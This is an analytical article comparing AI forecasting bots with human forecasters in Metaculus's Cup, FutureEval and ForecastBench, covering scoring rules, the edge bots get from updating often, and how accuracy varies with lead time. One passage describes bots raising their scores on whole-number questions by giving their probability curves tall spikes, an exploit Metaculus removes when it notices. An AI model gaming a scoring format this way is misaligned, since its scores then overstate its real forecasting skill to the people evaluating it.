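Luck should not repeat from one season to the next, so repeat placings are evidence of skill. Alexander found that four of the spring top ten were also in the summer top ten. If the top ten places had gone at random to the same 54 regular forecasters in both seasons, about two would have repeated, and four or more would have repeated about 7% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the leaders were better than the other regulars, but luck could still have mattered a lot, since the other six dropped out of the top ten and the summer standings were not final.

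Cassi and manticAI, fourth and fifth in the Cup on August 20, had both finished in the top ten of the spring bot tournament, which had different questions and mostly different opponents. Two bots are unlikely to have done well in both contests by luck alone.

Placings like these reflect overall accuracy, so a bot could place well every season without being any better at short range than at long range. A real difference between the two would also have to repeat across seasons. To test for one, researchers could calculate how much larger a bot's lead was on short questions than on long ones of the same type in the spring, then check whether the difference appeared again in the summer and fall.

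## How much can a bot gain by updating its forecasts more often?

A bot that keeps its forecasts more up to date than people do can finish near the top of the Cup season after season, even if it judges events no better than they do. Because the Cup averages scores over each question's lifetime, two forecasters who agree when a question opens can get very different scores if only one of them updates the forecast.

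### Coverage and part-time entrants

Mantic's eighth place in the summer 2025 Cup surprised the other entrants. They had expected the best bot to score 40% as much as the top human performers, and it scored over 80%. Wilson's caution about the result appeared in a TIME article that September, excerpted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours. The article cited the small number of questions, the many amateurs and the scoring, which rewards entrants for forecasting early, answering many questions and updating often. A bot that is less accurate than its human competitors can therefore still rank highly by revising constantly as news comes in, which the article called an unfair advantage.

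Under the rules, a revision helps only if it moves the forecast closer to what happens. Good forecasters also lose points by starting late, especially on short questions. Someone who first looks at Monday's new questions on Wednesday misses two days, which is 29% of the lifetime of a one-week question but only 3% of a two-month one.

Bots can do this work cheaply. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast from FutureSearch's system, and the forecast took five minutes. A person who spent five minutes a day on each of 25 open Cup questions would need about two hours a day for four months. At Alexander's price, daily bot forecasts on those questions would cost $200 a day, but developers can pay much less. In Metaculus's survey of its fall 2025 bot tournament, the top 15 prize winners spent about $1.40 per question, which would come to $35 a day.

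Most people in the Cup do nothing like this. Wilson compared Metaculus's own bots with the whole field and then with the regulars, who had forecast on more than 75% of the questions.

| Cup | Language model in Metaculus's bot | Place in the whole field | Place among regulars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
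| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

Metaculus's bot finished in the top 7% of the field each time, but in the bottom half of the regulars. Its place is the same in both columns, so everyone who finished ahead of it was a regular. Mantic's bot must therefore have finished eighth among about 51 regulars in summer 2025, which is still a strong result.

Part-time entrants can't explain a close race for first place, though. If *n* people have forecasts standing on a question, the gap between any two of their peer scores is

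100 × (one log score − the other log score) × *n*/(*n* − 1)

The formula no longer includes the other entrants' forecasts. Hundreds of outdated forecasts add almost the same amount to the score of every bot or person who keeps their own forecasts current. Updating can therefore explain laertes's lead over Shindel in August only if laertes updated faster or better than Shindel did.

### An event with a constant daily risk

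Suppose a question asks whether a government will fall within 90 days. The chance is 30%, with a constant risk of about 0.4% a day. Dana and Eli both start at the correct 30%. Dana lowers the forecast each day that the government survives, and Eli leaves it alone.

The government has a 70% chance of surviving all 90 days. With a constant risk, its chance of surviving the days that remain after day *t* is 0.7 raised to the power (1 − *t*/90). Dana's forecast is therefore

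*p*(*t*) = 1 − 0.7^(1 − *t*/90)

This gives 21% on day 30, 11% on day 60 and 4% on day 80.

If the government never falls, Dana's head-to-head score against Eli on day *t* is

100 × ln(0.7^(1 − *t*/90) / 0.7) = 35.7 × *t*/90

It rises in a straight line from 0 at the start to 35.7 at the end, so the average over the lifetime is half that, or about 17.8 points.

If the government falls, Dana loses, because Eli gave the event a higher probability on every day after the first. Dana's daily score is then 100 × ln(*p*(*t*) / 0.3), which is −35 on day 30 and −98 on day 60. The days after the fall count as zero in the 90-day average.

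| What happens | Dana's last forecast | Dana's score against Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Government falls on day 30 | 21% | −5 |
| Government falls on day 60 | 11% | −26 |
| Government falls on day 80 | 4% | −58 |
| Government survives | Near 0% | +18 |

Weighting each possible day by the chance that the government falls then gives an average loss of 20.0 points. The average over all outcomes is

0.7 × 17.8 + 0.3 × (−20.0) = +6.5 points

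These figures treat Dana's daily revisions as a smooth decline, which changes the scores in the table by about a point at most.

Dana can get most of this gain without revising daily. Two revisions, on days 30 and 60, would earn 5.3 of the 6.5 points, and weekly revisions would earn all but about 0.1. So if the only new information is that time has passed, a person who checks every question weekly would score only about 0.1 points per question less than a bot that checks daily. At that rate, the bot would need about 400 questions to build up the 40-point lead that laertes had over Shindel.

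### The rule for early resolution

Dana's average gain depends on how Metaculus treats questions that resolve early. If Metaculus divided by the number of days the question had been open, Dana would lose 16 points instead of 5 from a fall on day 30. The average loss would grow to 29 points, and the overall gain would shrink from 6.5 to 3.8.

As with the question about Putin's visit, the actual rule removes the reward for starting near 100%. Metaculus gives the example of an employee who has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and being fired immediately. An employee who passes still has a 5% chance of losing the job at the end of the year. An honest forecaster therefore puts the total chance of job loss at 24% this week and lowers it to 5% if the employee passes. A manipulative forecaster starts at 99% before making the same drop to 5%.

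Metaculus scores both the manipulator and the honest forecaster against a constant forecast of 50%. If it divided scores by the time the question was actually open, the manipulator would average 68 points and the honest forecaster 36. Under the actual rule, the manipulator averages 48 and the honest forecaster 56. Dana's 6.5 points are therefore a legitimate reward for more accurate forecasts.

### Updating without better judgment

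Dana and Eli have the same forecast on the day the question opens, and a spot score taken then would be zero. All of Dana's advantage comes from later updates.

A bot could even start with worse judgment than Eli and still finish ahead, which is the situation the TIME article warned about. If it overestimated the risk and opened at 45%, then lowered its forecast every day as Dana does, a spot score at the opening would put it 4.7 points behind Eli on average, but it would finish 4.3 points ahead over the full 90 days. It could open as high as about 55% and still roughly match someone who opened at the right answer, 30%, and never updated.

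Metaculus designed its comparisons between bots and professionals to limit this effect. It counts only the forecasts standing when the Community Prediction becomes public, according to its *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*. In the bot tournament described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, questions stayed open to bots for only 90 minutes, so bots couldn't follow a story for weeks. Bots may still have had slightly fresher news, because those 90 minutes came at the end of the three days the Pros had to answer. A Pro who answered on the first day and never checked again would have missed up to three days of events. That difference is much smaller than the Cup allows, and continuous updating can't explain why the bot and Pro teams finished so close together in 2026.

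### Short questions, long questions and news

If the opponent never revises, the number of days doesn't change how much a forecaster gains from adjusting for passing time, as long as the total risk is the same. A nine-day question with a 30% total risk would give Dana the same 6.5 points against Eli as the 90-day one. If the nine-day question instead has the same daily risk as the 90-day one, its total risk is only 3.5%, and Dana's average gain falls to 0.9 points. Bots could therefore gain more on long questions against people who forecast once and leave.

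Forecasters who update on a fixed schedule lose more points on short questions. Someone who updates every 30 days never updates on a 30-day question and misses the full 6.5-point gain from updating, but misses only 1.2 points on a 90-day question with the same total risk.

The effect is larger when news breaks. Suppose an announcement raises the correct probability from 30% to 80%. A bot changes its forecast at once, and a person stays at 30% for a while. For each day of delay, the bot's average daily lead is

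0.8 × 100 ln(0.80/0.30) + 0.2 × 100 ln(0.20/0.70) = 53.4 points

The effect on the question's score depends on how much of the lifetime the delay takes up.

| Person's delay | Bot's average gain on a 14-day question | Bot's average gain on a 90-day question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 3 days | 11.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 7 days | 26.7 points | 4.2 points |

By updating one day sooner on ten such announcements, a bot would gain about 38 points on two-week questions, nearly the whole gap between laertes and Shindel, and about 6 points on 90-day questions. Longer questions leave more time for news, and the gains would be about equal if the 90-day questions had six times as many announcements.

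Updating can also make a bot look better at short range within a single question. Of Dana's 6.5 points, 0.2 come from the first 30 days, 1.5 from the next 30 and 4.8 from the last 30. A researcher who sorted these forecasts by the time left until the deadline would find that Dana was barely better than Eli at long range and much better at short range, even though they agreed when the question opened. The split reported in September could therefore appear even if bots and people had equally good judgment at every range, because people let more of their forecasts go out of date.

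### How often did the leaders revise?

Nobody appears to have published how often laertes, Shindel or the other leaders revised their forecasts in the summer Cup. Surveys of bot makers don't provide this information either. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* tested 33 features of the bots in its spring 2026 tournament, including cost per question and team size, but not how often the bots revised their forecasts. Developers had little reason to build bots that revised their forecasts for that tournament's short questions.

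Some bots appear to follow events closely. De Neufville reports that Preseen's agent monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel schedule, which mattered for one Metaculus question. Preseen's bot also won Market Pulse, where Metaculus says bots need to update continuously while questions are open. The win shows that a bot can do well under such rules, though it may have owed more to good financial forecasts than to speed.

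Laertes's record is also weak evidence that it gains a lot by updating. In spring 2026 it made the top ten in the Cup, where revising forecasts helps, but not in the bot tournament, where revising could hardly help. The evidence is weak because laertes was among the ten best bots on the two-thirds of the tournament's questions that the Pros didn't answer, and because cassi and manticAI did well in both contests.

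A researcher with access to the dated forecasts could measure the advantage by rescoring the leading bots as if they had updated only once a week, using only each Monday's forecast. If laertes then fell well behind Shindel, the speed of its updates would explain much of its lead. Little change in the order would suggest that its judgment mattered more.

### Is prompt updating a forecasting skill?

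Calling the advantage unfair assumes that a forecaster's job is to judge each question once. Metaculus suggests thinking of a year-long question as a separate question for each day, in which case a forecaster who stops updating answers most of them with old information. On day 80 of the example, anyone who consulted Eli's forecast would see a 30% chance that the government would fall before the deadline, when the correct figure was 4%. Metaculus also says frequent updating is one reason the Community Prediction beats most of the forecasters who contribute to it. The crowd has the same advantage as a bot because someone in it has usually seen the latest news.

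Organizations that follow many subjects value frequent updates. Vassalo doubted that RAND's human forecasters could regularly update forecasts on everything RAND follows, and he told TIME that he would have settled for a bot as good as the crowd. A bot could track hundreds of questions and show him which ones deserved an expert's time.

Updating often can also lower a bot's score. Suppose the correct probability stays at 30%, but a bot reruns its research every day and its forecast swings between 20% and 40%. It would lose an average of 2.5 points to someone who stayed at 30%, more than a third of what Dana gained by updating. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues that not overreacting to news is a skill. It cites a question about the Federal Reserve on which its superforecasters barely changed their forecast, because the Fed had given no signal, and were right.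 It says an AI that relies on market prices can't hold steady in this way, because its forecast will move whenever the market does.

How much the advantage should count depends on how someone will use the forecasts. A ministry that monitors a crisis for months needs probabilities that stay current, and the Cup's lifetime average is a reasonable measure of who provides them. An investor who wants one forecast before a decision will get a fresh answer from either a bot or a person, so a spot score is the better guide.

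## How do the best bots compare with professional forecasters?

Metaculus also runs a contest called FutureEval, formerly AI Benchmarking, which gives the same questions to bots and to ten Pro Forecasters. It scores one forecast from each, so bots gain nothing from weeks of updating. As a team, the Pros have outscored a team of the ten best bots in all six seasons in which Metaculus has compared them. Their average lead was 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026.

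### How FutureEval works

Wilson (2026) published the results of the spring tournament in September under the title *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The tournament ran from January 7 to April 15 and had 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers. Metaculus released a new question to the bots every two hours. It annulled 30 of the 327 questions, leaving 297.

Metaculus drew 100 of the questions at random for the Pros, with some limits to spread out their work, and later dropped one because its wording was ambiguous. The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots answered during the last 90 minutes of that time. The Pros could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments, but the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

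The questions covered the same subjects as the main site, from elections to cryptocurrencies. One asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Another asked for the average price of gasoline in the United States in April, which was $4.103 a gallon.

Metaculus forms the bot team from the ten bots with the highest total spot peer scores on the questions that the Pros don't answer. Choosing them by their results on the shared questions would favor bots that had been lucky on those questions. Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts into one. It uses the median for yes-or-no questions, the medians rescaled to add up to 100% for multiple-choice questions, and the average of the members' probability curves for numeric questions. It gives the two combined forecasts a head-to-head score when the question closes.

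### The team scores

A negative score in the table means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
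| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (implied by the p-value) |

Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result. If the teams had been equally accurate, chance would have produced a difference at least that large 93.5% of the time. With an average of −0.26, that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in the spring. The summer score is closer to zero but less precise, so either team could really have been 6 points better. The change between the two seasons was far from statistically significant (p = 0.784).

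The big change came earlier, between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, when the bot team gained 18.8 points, about four times the standard error of that difference. Metaculus gave the Pros three days per question in 2026 instead of two, but this should have helped the Pros, so it doesn't explain the bots' gain. Without a team score for fall 2025, nobody can tell whether the bots caught up gradually or all at once.

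The scores before that had shown no improvement, even though the bots were getting better. Metaculus ran a bot on OpenAI's GPT-4o with only small changes to its setup, and it fell from 4th place in the third quarter of 2024 to 82nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 as stronger bots entered. Metaculus suggested that the Pros had improved too. The Pros it asked said that learning to work as a team and borrowing each other's methods had helped them more than AI tools had. Metaculus also noted that numeric and multiple-choice questions, which were hard for bots, had not appeared before 2025.

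Bots have since improved on all three types of question.

| Question type | Bot team's score, second quarter of 2025 | Bot team's score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |

The shared questions also included fewer multiple-choice questions in 2026 (9 instead of 17), but this had little effect on the average score. With the 2025 mix of questions, the spring scores would have averaged about −1.6 instead of −1.25.

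The bots' lead on numeric questions may not reflect better forecasting. When the answer has to be a whole number, such as the number of planes Airbus delivers in a month, a bot can raise its score by giving its probability curve tall spikes at the whole numbers and nothing between them. People, who enter their curves by hand, can't easily do the same. When Metaculus notices such questions, it converts them to a format that removes the advantage. Its site also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range, which spares bots their worst scores. Metaculus advises readers not to rely much on any of the results by question type, because the samples are small.

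In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. This can happen when one team is more confident. Suppose the Pros give each of many unlikely events a 5% chance and the bots give each a 10% chance. The Pros outscore the bots by 5.4 points each time an event doesn't happen, and the bots outscore the Pros by 69.3 points each time one does. If about 7% of the events happen, the Pros win 93% of the questions, but the average scores are equal. The Pros' 64% is therefore weak evidence that they were more accurate.

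### Why the Pros did better as individuals

Metaculus also ranks Pros and bots individually on the shared questions. All ten Pros finished above every bot in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, Pros took nine of the top ten places. That summer, when 274 bots took part, Pros took six of the top ten places, including the first four.

If ten Pros and ten equally good bots finished in random order, Pros would take the first four places only about 4% of the time. That is some evidence that the best Pros were still ahead of the best bots in the summer. But the Pros read each other's forecasts, so their scores probably rise and fall together, which makes it more likely that Pros would take the first four places even if the bots were equally good.

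Metaculus published the top 20 for the spring, with the Pros' names removed. Some of its places show how small the differences were.

| Place in spring 2026 | Forecaster | Average spot peer score | Questions answered (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pro A | 25.30 | 99 |
| 9 | Pro I | 20.57 | 98 |
| 10 | GreeneiBot2 | 20.49 | 94 |
| 11 | Preseen-Atlas | 19.29 | 97 |
| 12 | Pro J | 18.58 | 99 |
| 14 | cassi | 17.43 | 97 |
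| 15 | Preseen-Chestnut | 23.16 | 71 |
| 19 | manticAI | 12.87 | 99 |

The ten Pros averaged 22.6 points, only about 2 more than the highest-placed bot, GreeneiBot2. The ranking uses total points, so missed questions also lowered the bots' ranks. GreeneiBot2 missed five questions and would have ranked above Pro I if it had earned its average score on them. Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average than six of the Pros, but it answered only 71 questions and might have been lucky.

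Pros can see one another's forecasts and revise their own before a question closes. A Pro who starts at 40%, for example, can reconsider after seeing nine respected colleagues near 20%. Each bot forecasts without seeing the Pros' forecasts or those of the other bots on its team. Even in the individual ranking, then, the Pros have some of the benefit of a team, and the bots don't. Good Judgment objects to comparing AI with superforecasters who worked mostly alone, citing randomized trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

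Combining bots' forecasts can remove some of their individual errors. Suppose each of many events has a 70% chance of happening, and three bots take turns forecasting 50%, 70% and 90%, so that each question gets one of each. Each bot scores an average of 7.9 points per question less than someone who always forecasts the correct 70%. The median of the three forecasts is always 70%, so it loses no points, even though no individual bot has improved. If all three bots forecast 90% on the same question, the median is also 90%, and combining them doesn't help.

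The real gain from combining bots was smaller. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Many of the best bots probably share errors because they use the same models. Nine of the ten highest-placed developers who answered Metaculus's survey used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for their final forecasts.

Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. All 274 summer bots together scored −12.08 against the Pros, almost 12 points worse than the ten best together. So only a small, carefully chosen group of bots has caught up with professionals, and in the summer this was clearer for the group's combined forecast than for any one bot.

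### How much does the scaffold add?

Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which show what a language model can do with one search and a short prompt. They used to be among the best bots.

| Season | Model in Metaculus's best simple bot | Place among all bots |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | GPT-4o | 4th of 55 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | o1-preview | 6th of 44 |
| First quarter of 2025 | o1 | 1st of 45 |
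| Second quarter of 2025 | o3 | 2nd of 96 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 18th of 173 |

After the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus concluded that the underlying model mattered more than the scaffold. Few outside developers used o3 that quarter because of its cost, which helped the simple bot that used it. In fall 2025 the best simple bot placed 14th of 134, and Metaculus found that scaffolds made a much larger difference once everyone had a leading model.

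Metaculus' *FutureEval*, an overview of the project, estimates that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models if the developer starts with a strong model. Alexander noted in July 2026 that this estimate was about nine months old, and several people in the field told him it was too low. His own estimate in November was six months. These figures are imprecise, but all imply that a general-purpose model would soon match today's specialized bots.

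Alexander put the rate of improvement on Metaculus's leaderboard of models at 0.9 points a month, or about 8 points over nine months. Extending that trend, he estimated that the best bots were at about 31 in July and top Pros at 36, which would put them level around the end of the year. He based this projection on the scores of simple bots and did not include the FutureEval teams, which were already close by then.

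The simple bots' fall to 18th place probably makes scaffolds look more valuable than they are. Metaculus kept each of its bots unchanged throughout the spring season, while other developers could switch to newer models. Its best bot ran on GPT-5.1, and most of the leading developers had GPT-5.4. A newer model doesn't always forecast better, though. Metaculus's GPT-5.2 bot averaged 8.6 points against the other simple bots, and its GPT-5.1 bot averaged 11.3.

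Developers can also improve the same model's forecasts by letting it reason for longer. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and the higher setting did better for all eight. For GPT-5.1, the difference was almost 7 points. The fair comparison for a specialized bot is therefore a simple bot with the same model and reasoning setting.

### Can bots win the Cup and still trail the best Pros?

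The bots that led the Cup in August had not beaten the Pros in the spring. Cassi and manticAI finished below all ten Pros on the shared questions. Laertes, the Cup's leader, did well enough on the other questions to make the bot team but did not reach the top 20 on the shared ones. Developers may have improved these bots by the summer.

A slightly worse forecaster can finish first in one season. Suppose a bot scores an average of 2 points less per question than a Pro, and the difference between their scores on each question has a standard deviation of 30 points. Over 50 questions, the bot would finish 100 points behind on average, but luck would typically move the result by about 212 points in either direction, so the bot would beat the Pro nearly a third of the time.

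The opponents also differ. Anyone can enter the Cup, and because Metaculus hides the names of the Pros in FutureEval, outsiders can't tell how many of them competed in both. A Pro who enters the Cup competes alone rather than in a selected group of ten. Cup entrants can also use the Community Prediction to improve their forecasts once it is visible, whereas FutureEval bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Because of these differences, and because the Cup awards points for prompt updating, a bot could win the Cup without being able to match the best Pros when each makes a single forecast. The Cup and FutureEval results conflict only if someone takes the Cup win as proof that a bot has better judgment than any professional.

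### What FutureEval can show about range

The spring questions resolved between January and May, so a question could run for at most a little under five months if asked in the first week, or about seven weeks if asked in the final week. In July, Good Judgment objected that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, "which necessarily limits the conclusions". It also cited the Pros' large lead in every comparison until then, but the spring results had not yet come out.

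The best individual Pros were still ahead of the best bots in both 2026 seasons on FutureEval's questions, which resolve within months. If "long-range" in the September report meant a year or more, the top human forecasters' lead was not limited to long-range questions. But if it meant the later part of a four-month season, FutureEval includes both short-range and long-range questions, and the Pros' lead could have come mainly from the long-range ones.

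The team scores could hide the same pattern. If the bots led by 4 points on the half of the questions with the nearest deadlines and trailed by 6 on the other half, their average would be −1, close to the actual spring score. Metaculus's spring analysis divides the results by question type but not by lead time, so it doesn't show whether such a split exists.

Metaculus links to code and data from the tournament, and FutureEval is better suited to this test than the Cup. Each forecast counts at one moment, so its lead time is the time from the question's close to its deadline, and updating can't create a false difference. The shared questions were also chosen at random, so nobody picked them to suit the Pros.

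The spring tournament was also just large enough to detect a 10-point difference, which is the gap between the bots' 4-point lead and 6-point deficit in the example. Splitting its 99 shared questions by deadline would leave about 50 in each half, enough given that season's low level of variation.

The researcher would still need to compare questions of the same type. Many numeric questions are about the next official figure for car deliveries, gasoline prices or something similar. If those questions had earlier deadlines than the rest, the bots' higher scores on numeric questions would look like an advantage at short range. Using only the 63 yes-or-no questions would avoid this but raise the smallest difference the test could reliably detect to about 13 points.

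## What does ForecastBench show about accuracy at different lead times?

ForecastBench collects forecasts at eight fixed lead times, from a week to ten years, which makes it a more direct test of short-range and long-range skill than the Cup or FutureEval. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the first round in July 2024. Forecasts for fixed dates more than a year ahead cannot resolve before July 2027, and the institute's leaderboards combine the shorter lead times into one score. The published results still allow a rough comparison between forecasts made 7 or 30 days ahead and those made 90 or 180 days ahead. In the 2024 round, the superforecasters' lead over the best model was about the same in both groups, but their lead over several other models was larger at the longer lead times.

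### Dataset and market questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two types of question. For one type, the dataset question, a program fills in a template with figures from a public source, such as stock prices, conflict records or chess ratings. One example asks whether the average temperature at a weather station in Abbeville, in northern France, will be higher on a later date than on the day the forecasts are due. Forecasters answer it for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead, and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years ahead, so the subject stays the same at every lead time.

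Market questions come from Metaculus and three other forecasting platforms. Each question has its own deadline, and forecasters give a single probability for it. One example, from *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. In the original design, the institute scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the platform's latest crowd forecast. A good early score on the Mars question would have shown only that a forecaster agreed with the crowd.

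A standard round has 250 questions of each type, according to conference slides on *ForecastBench* by Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025). The overall score weights the two types equally, however many of each have resolved.

In July 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters also answered a sample of 200 questions. The superforecasters had nine days. Each began alone with 20 questions, and about halfway through they could read and discuss one another's forecasts. On average, about eight superforecasters answered each question, and the institute took their median forecast.

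### What do scores of 68.9 and 68.8 mean?

In March 2026 the institute adopted a measure that rises with accuracy, unlike the Brier score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets 50. In October 2026, Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, put the superforecasters at 68.9 and the best specialized AI systems at 68.8. These convert to Brier scores as follows:

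Superforecasters: (1 − 0.689)² = 0.0967

Best AI: (1 − 0.688)² = 0.0973

The difference is 0.0006. The general public's 62.8 converts to 0.138, and the 61 that ordinary language models reached converts to 0.152. Someone could earn a score of 68.9 by giving a 68.9% probability to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't, so the score isn't the percentage of forecasts that were right.

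Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index, like the Brier score, gives forecasters the best expected result when they report what they believe. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an index of 58 if they say 70%, but 70 if they say 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the error. Its rankings don't change, because it applies the formula to average Brier scores, which keeps them in the same order.

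The institute also adjusts for difficulty, because people and current models answered different questions. For dataset questions, it estimates a separate effect for each question and each forecaster, so a poor score on a question everyone found hard counts less against the forecaster. For market questions on its main leaderboard, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts that of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, so a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. For example, if the price was 60% and the event happened, the market's error was 0.16. A forecaster who said 70% would have an error of 0.09 and an adjusted score of −0.07.

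Before calculating the index, the institute adds back the market's average error over the whole pool of questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) showed that this makes the index drift. The superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions is −0.0173. In August 2026 the market's average error was 0.0769, which gave them an index of 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6. In April, when the average error was about 0.056, the same forecasts had an index of 80.3, so index scores from different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters' overall score fell from 70.6 in March to 68.9 by October, but that doesn't mean anyone's forecasts got worse.

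### Results from a week to six months

The published leaderboards don't break down scores by lead time. The downloadable files give a resolution date for every dataset forecast, so a researcher could calculate the breakdown, but nobody appears to have published one. The totals in the paper and in Dominus's analysis imply that the superforecasters had roughly the following number of resolved questions at each lead time.

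| Lead time | Date for the July 2024 round | Resolved superforecaster questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | July 28, 2024 | about 105 |
| 30 days | August 20, 2024 | about 105 |
| 90 days | October 19, 2024 | about 105 |
| 180 days | January 17, 2025 | about 105 |
| 1 year | July 21, 2025 | about 100 |
| 3 years | July 21, 2027 | 0 |
| 5 years | July 20, 2029 | 0 |
| 10 years | July 19, 2034 | 0 |

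Models have answered many more questions. Dominus used results from 33 rounds. At 250 dataset questions per round, that would be about 8,000 questions with a seven-day resolution date. But since the first round was in July 2024, models have no resolved dataset forecasts made more than a year ahead either.

Karger and colleagues reported dataset scores for the 7-day and 30-day forecasts together, and again with the 90-day and 180-day forecasts added. Subtracting one total from the other gives the score for the longer lead times alone. The superforecasters averaged 0.135 on the first 210 forecasts and 0.118 on all 422, so on the other 212 they averaged

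(422 × 0.118 − 210 × 0.135) / 212 = 0.101

The same calculation works for every forecaster that appears in both sets of results. In the table, "step by step" means the model was prompted to list reasons for and against before answering, and "direct" means it gave only a probability.

| Forecaster | Brier score, 7 and 30 days | Brier score, 90 and 180 days | Gap to superforecasters, 7 and 30 days | Gap to superforecasters, 90 and 180 days |
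|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.135 | 0.101 | – | – |
| General public | 0.167 | 0.139 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step | 0.155 | 0.121 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 0.155 | 0.135 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.173 | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, direct | 0.177 | 0.147 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Mistral Large, step by step | 0.163 | 0.159 | 0.028 | 0.058 |
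| GPT-4, direct | 0.169 | 0.165 | 0.034 | 0.064 |

Everyone was more accurate at the longer lead times, probably because of the weather questions. Forecasters in July would struggle to say whether Abbeville would be warmer a week later, but could be almost certain that it would be colder in January. The institute drew equally on five data sources, one of which supplied the weather questions. If the Brier score on a fifth of the questions fell from 0.20 to 0.02, the average would fall by 0.036, about as much as the superforecasters' average did.

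The gap between people and models is more informative. On average, it rose from 0.031 to 0.042. It grew by at least 0.010 for four of the eight combinations of model and prompt that appear in both sets of results. For the other four, including two that also received news articles, the change was so small that it could be due to rounding.

This is weak evidence that models lost ground to the superforecasters as lead time grew. Karger and colleagues listed these eight because they had the best overall scores when only the 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts counted. Some had probably been lucky at short range, and that luck would fade at 90 and 180 days even if lead time made no difference. The sample is also small, with about 105 questions for each date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept pace with the superforecasters under one prompt and fell behind under another, so any disadvantage at longer range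 may have depended on how the model worked through the question as well as on what it knew.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about the systems that caught up with the superforecasters in 2026. It also only covers lead times up to six months.

### The announcement of parity in July 2026

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. They expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026. By March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had moved its central estimate to May 2027, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028. On July 16, near the early end of that interval, the institute announced that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind had probably matched superforecasters.

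Cassi's system ranked highest. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters the results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning to produce the final answer. The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. None of these is low enough to establish a difference, though a test on a small sample can miss a real difference.

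The institute warned that the results could shift as more questions resolved, and that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially. It considered the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better. It gave more weight to Cassi's lead on market questions than to AI's results on dataset questions, where models benefit from looking up large amounts of data and calculating base rates (how often similar events have happened before).

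Cassi's result covered only short lead times. Dominus lists the entry as Cassi-2026-05-10 and reports that an AI system first passed the superforecasters on market questions on June 29. New entries appear on the main leaderboard after 50 days, and June 29 is exactly 50 days after May 10, so this entry almost certainly made its first forecasts on May 10. By July 16, only its 7-day and 30-day dataset forecasts could have resolved, because its first 90-day forecasts were not due until August 8. All the market questions in its final scores had resolved within about ten weeks, whereas the superforecasters' questions had been given two years to resolve.

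The difficulty adjustment accounts for questions that are hard for every system, but not for one system losing more accuracy than others as lead times grow. If Cassi's system had that weakness, its July score would have been too favorable. Even the October standings could not include this entry's dataset forecasts with lead times beyond 90 days, because its first 180-day forecasts came due on November 6.

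The institute's preliminary leaderboard initially covers an even shorter range, because only seven-day forecasts can count when a system first joins. It includes only dataset questions, and a system joins once at least 225 of its questions have resolved, usually about ten days after it submits forecasts. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on this leaderboard, and the top three were from a developer called Torchcast. The institute expected many of the 17 to stay ahead of the superforecasters on dataset questions when they reached the main leaderboard.

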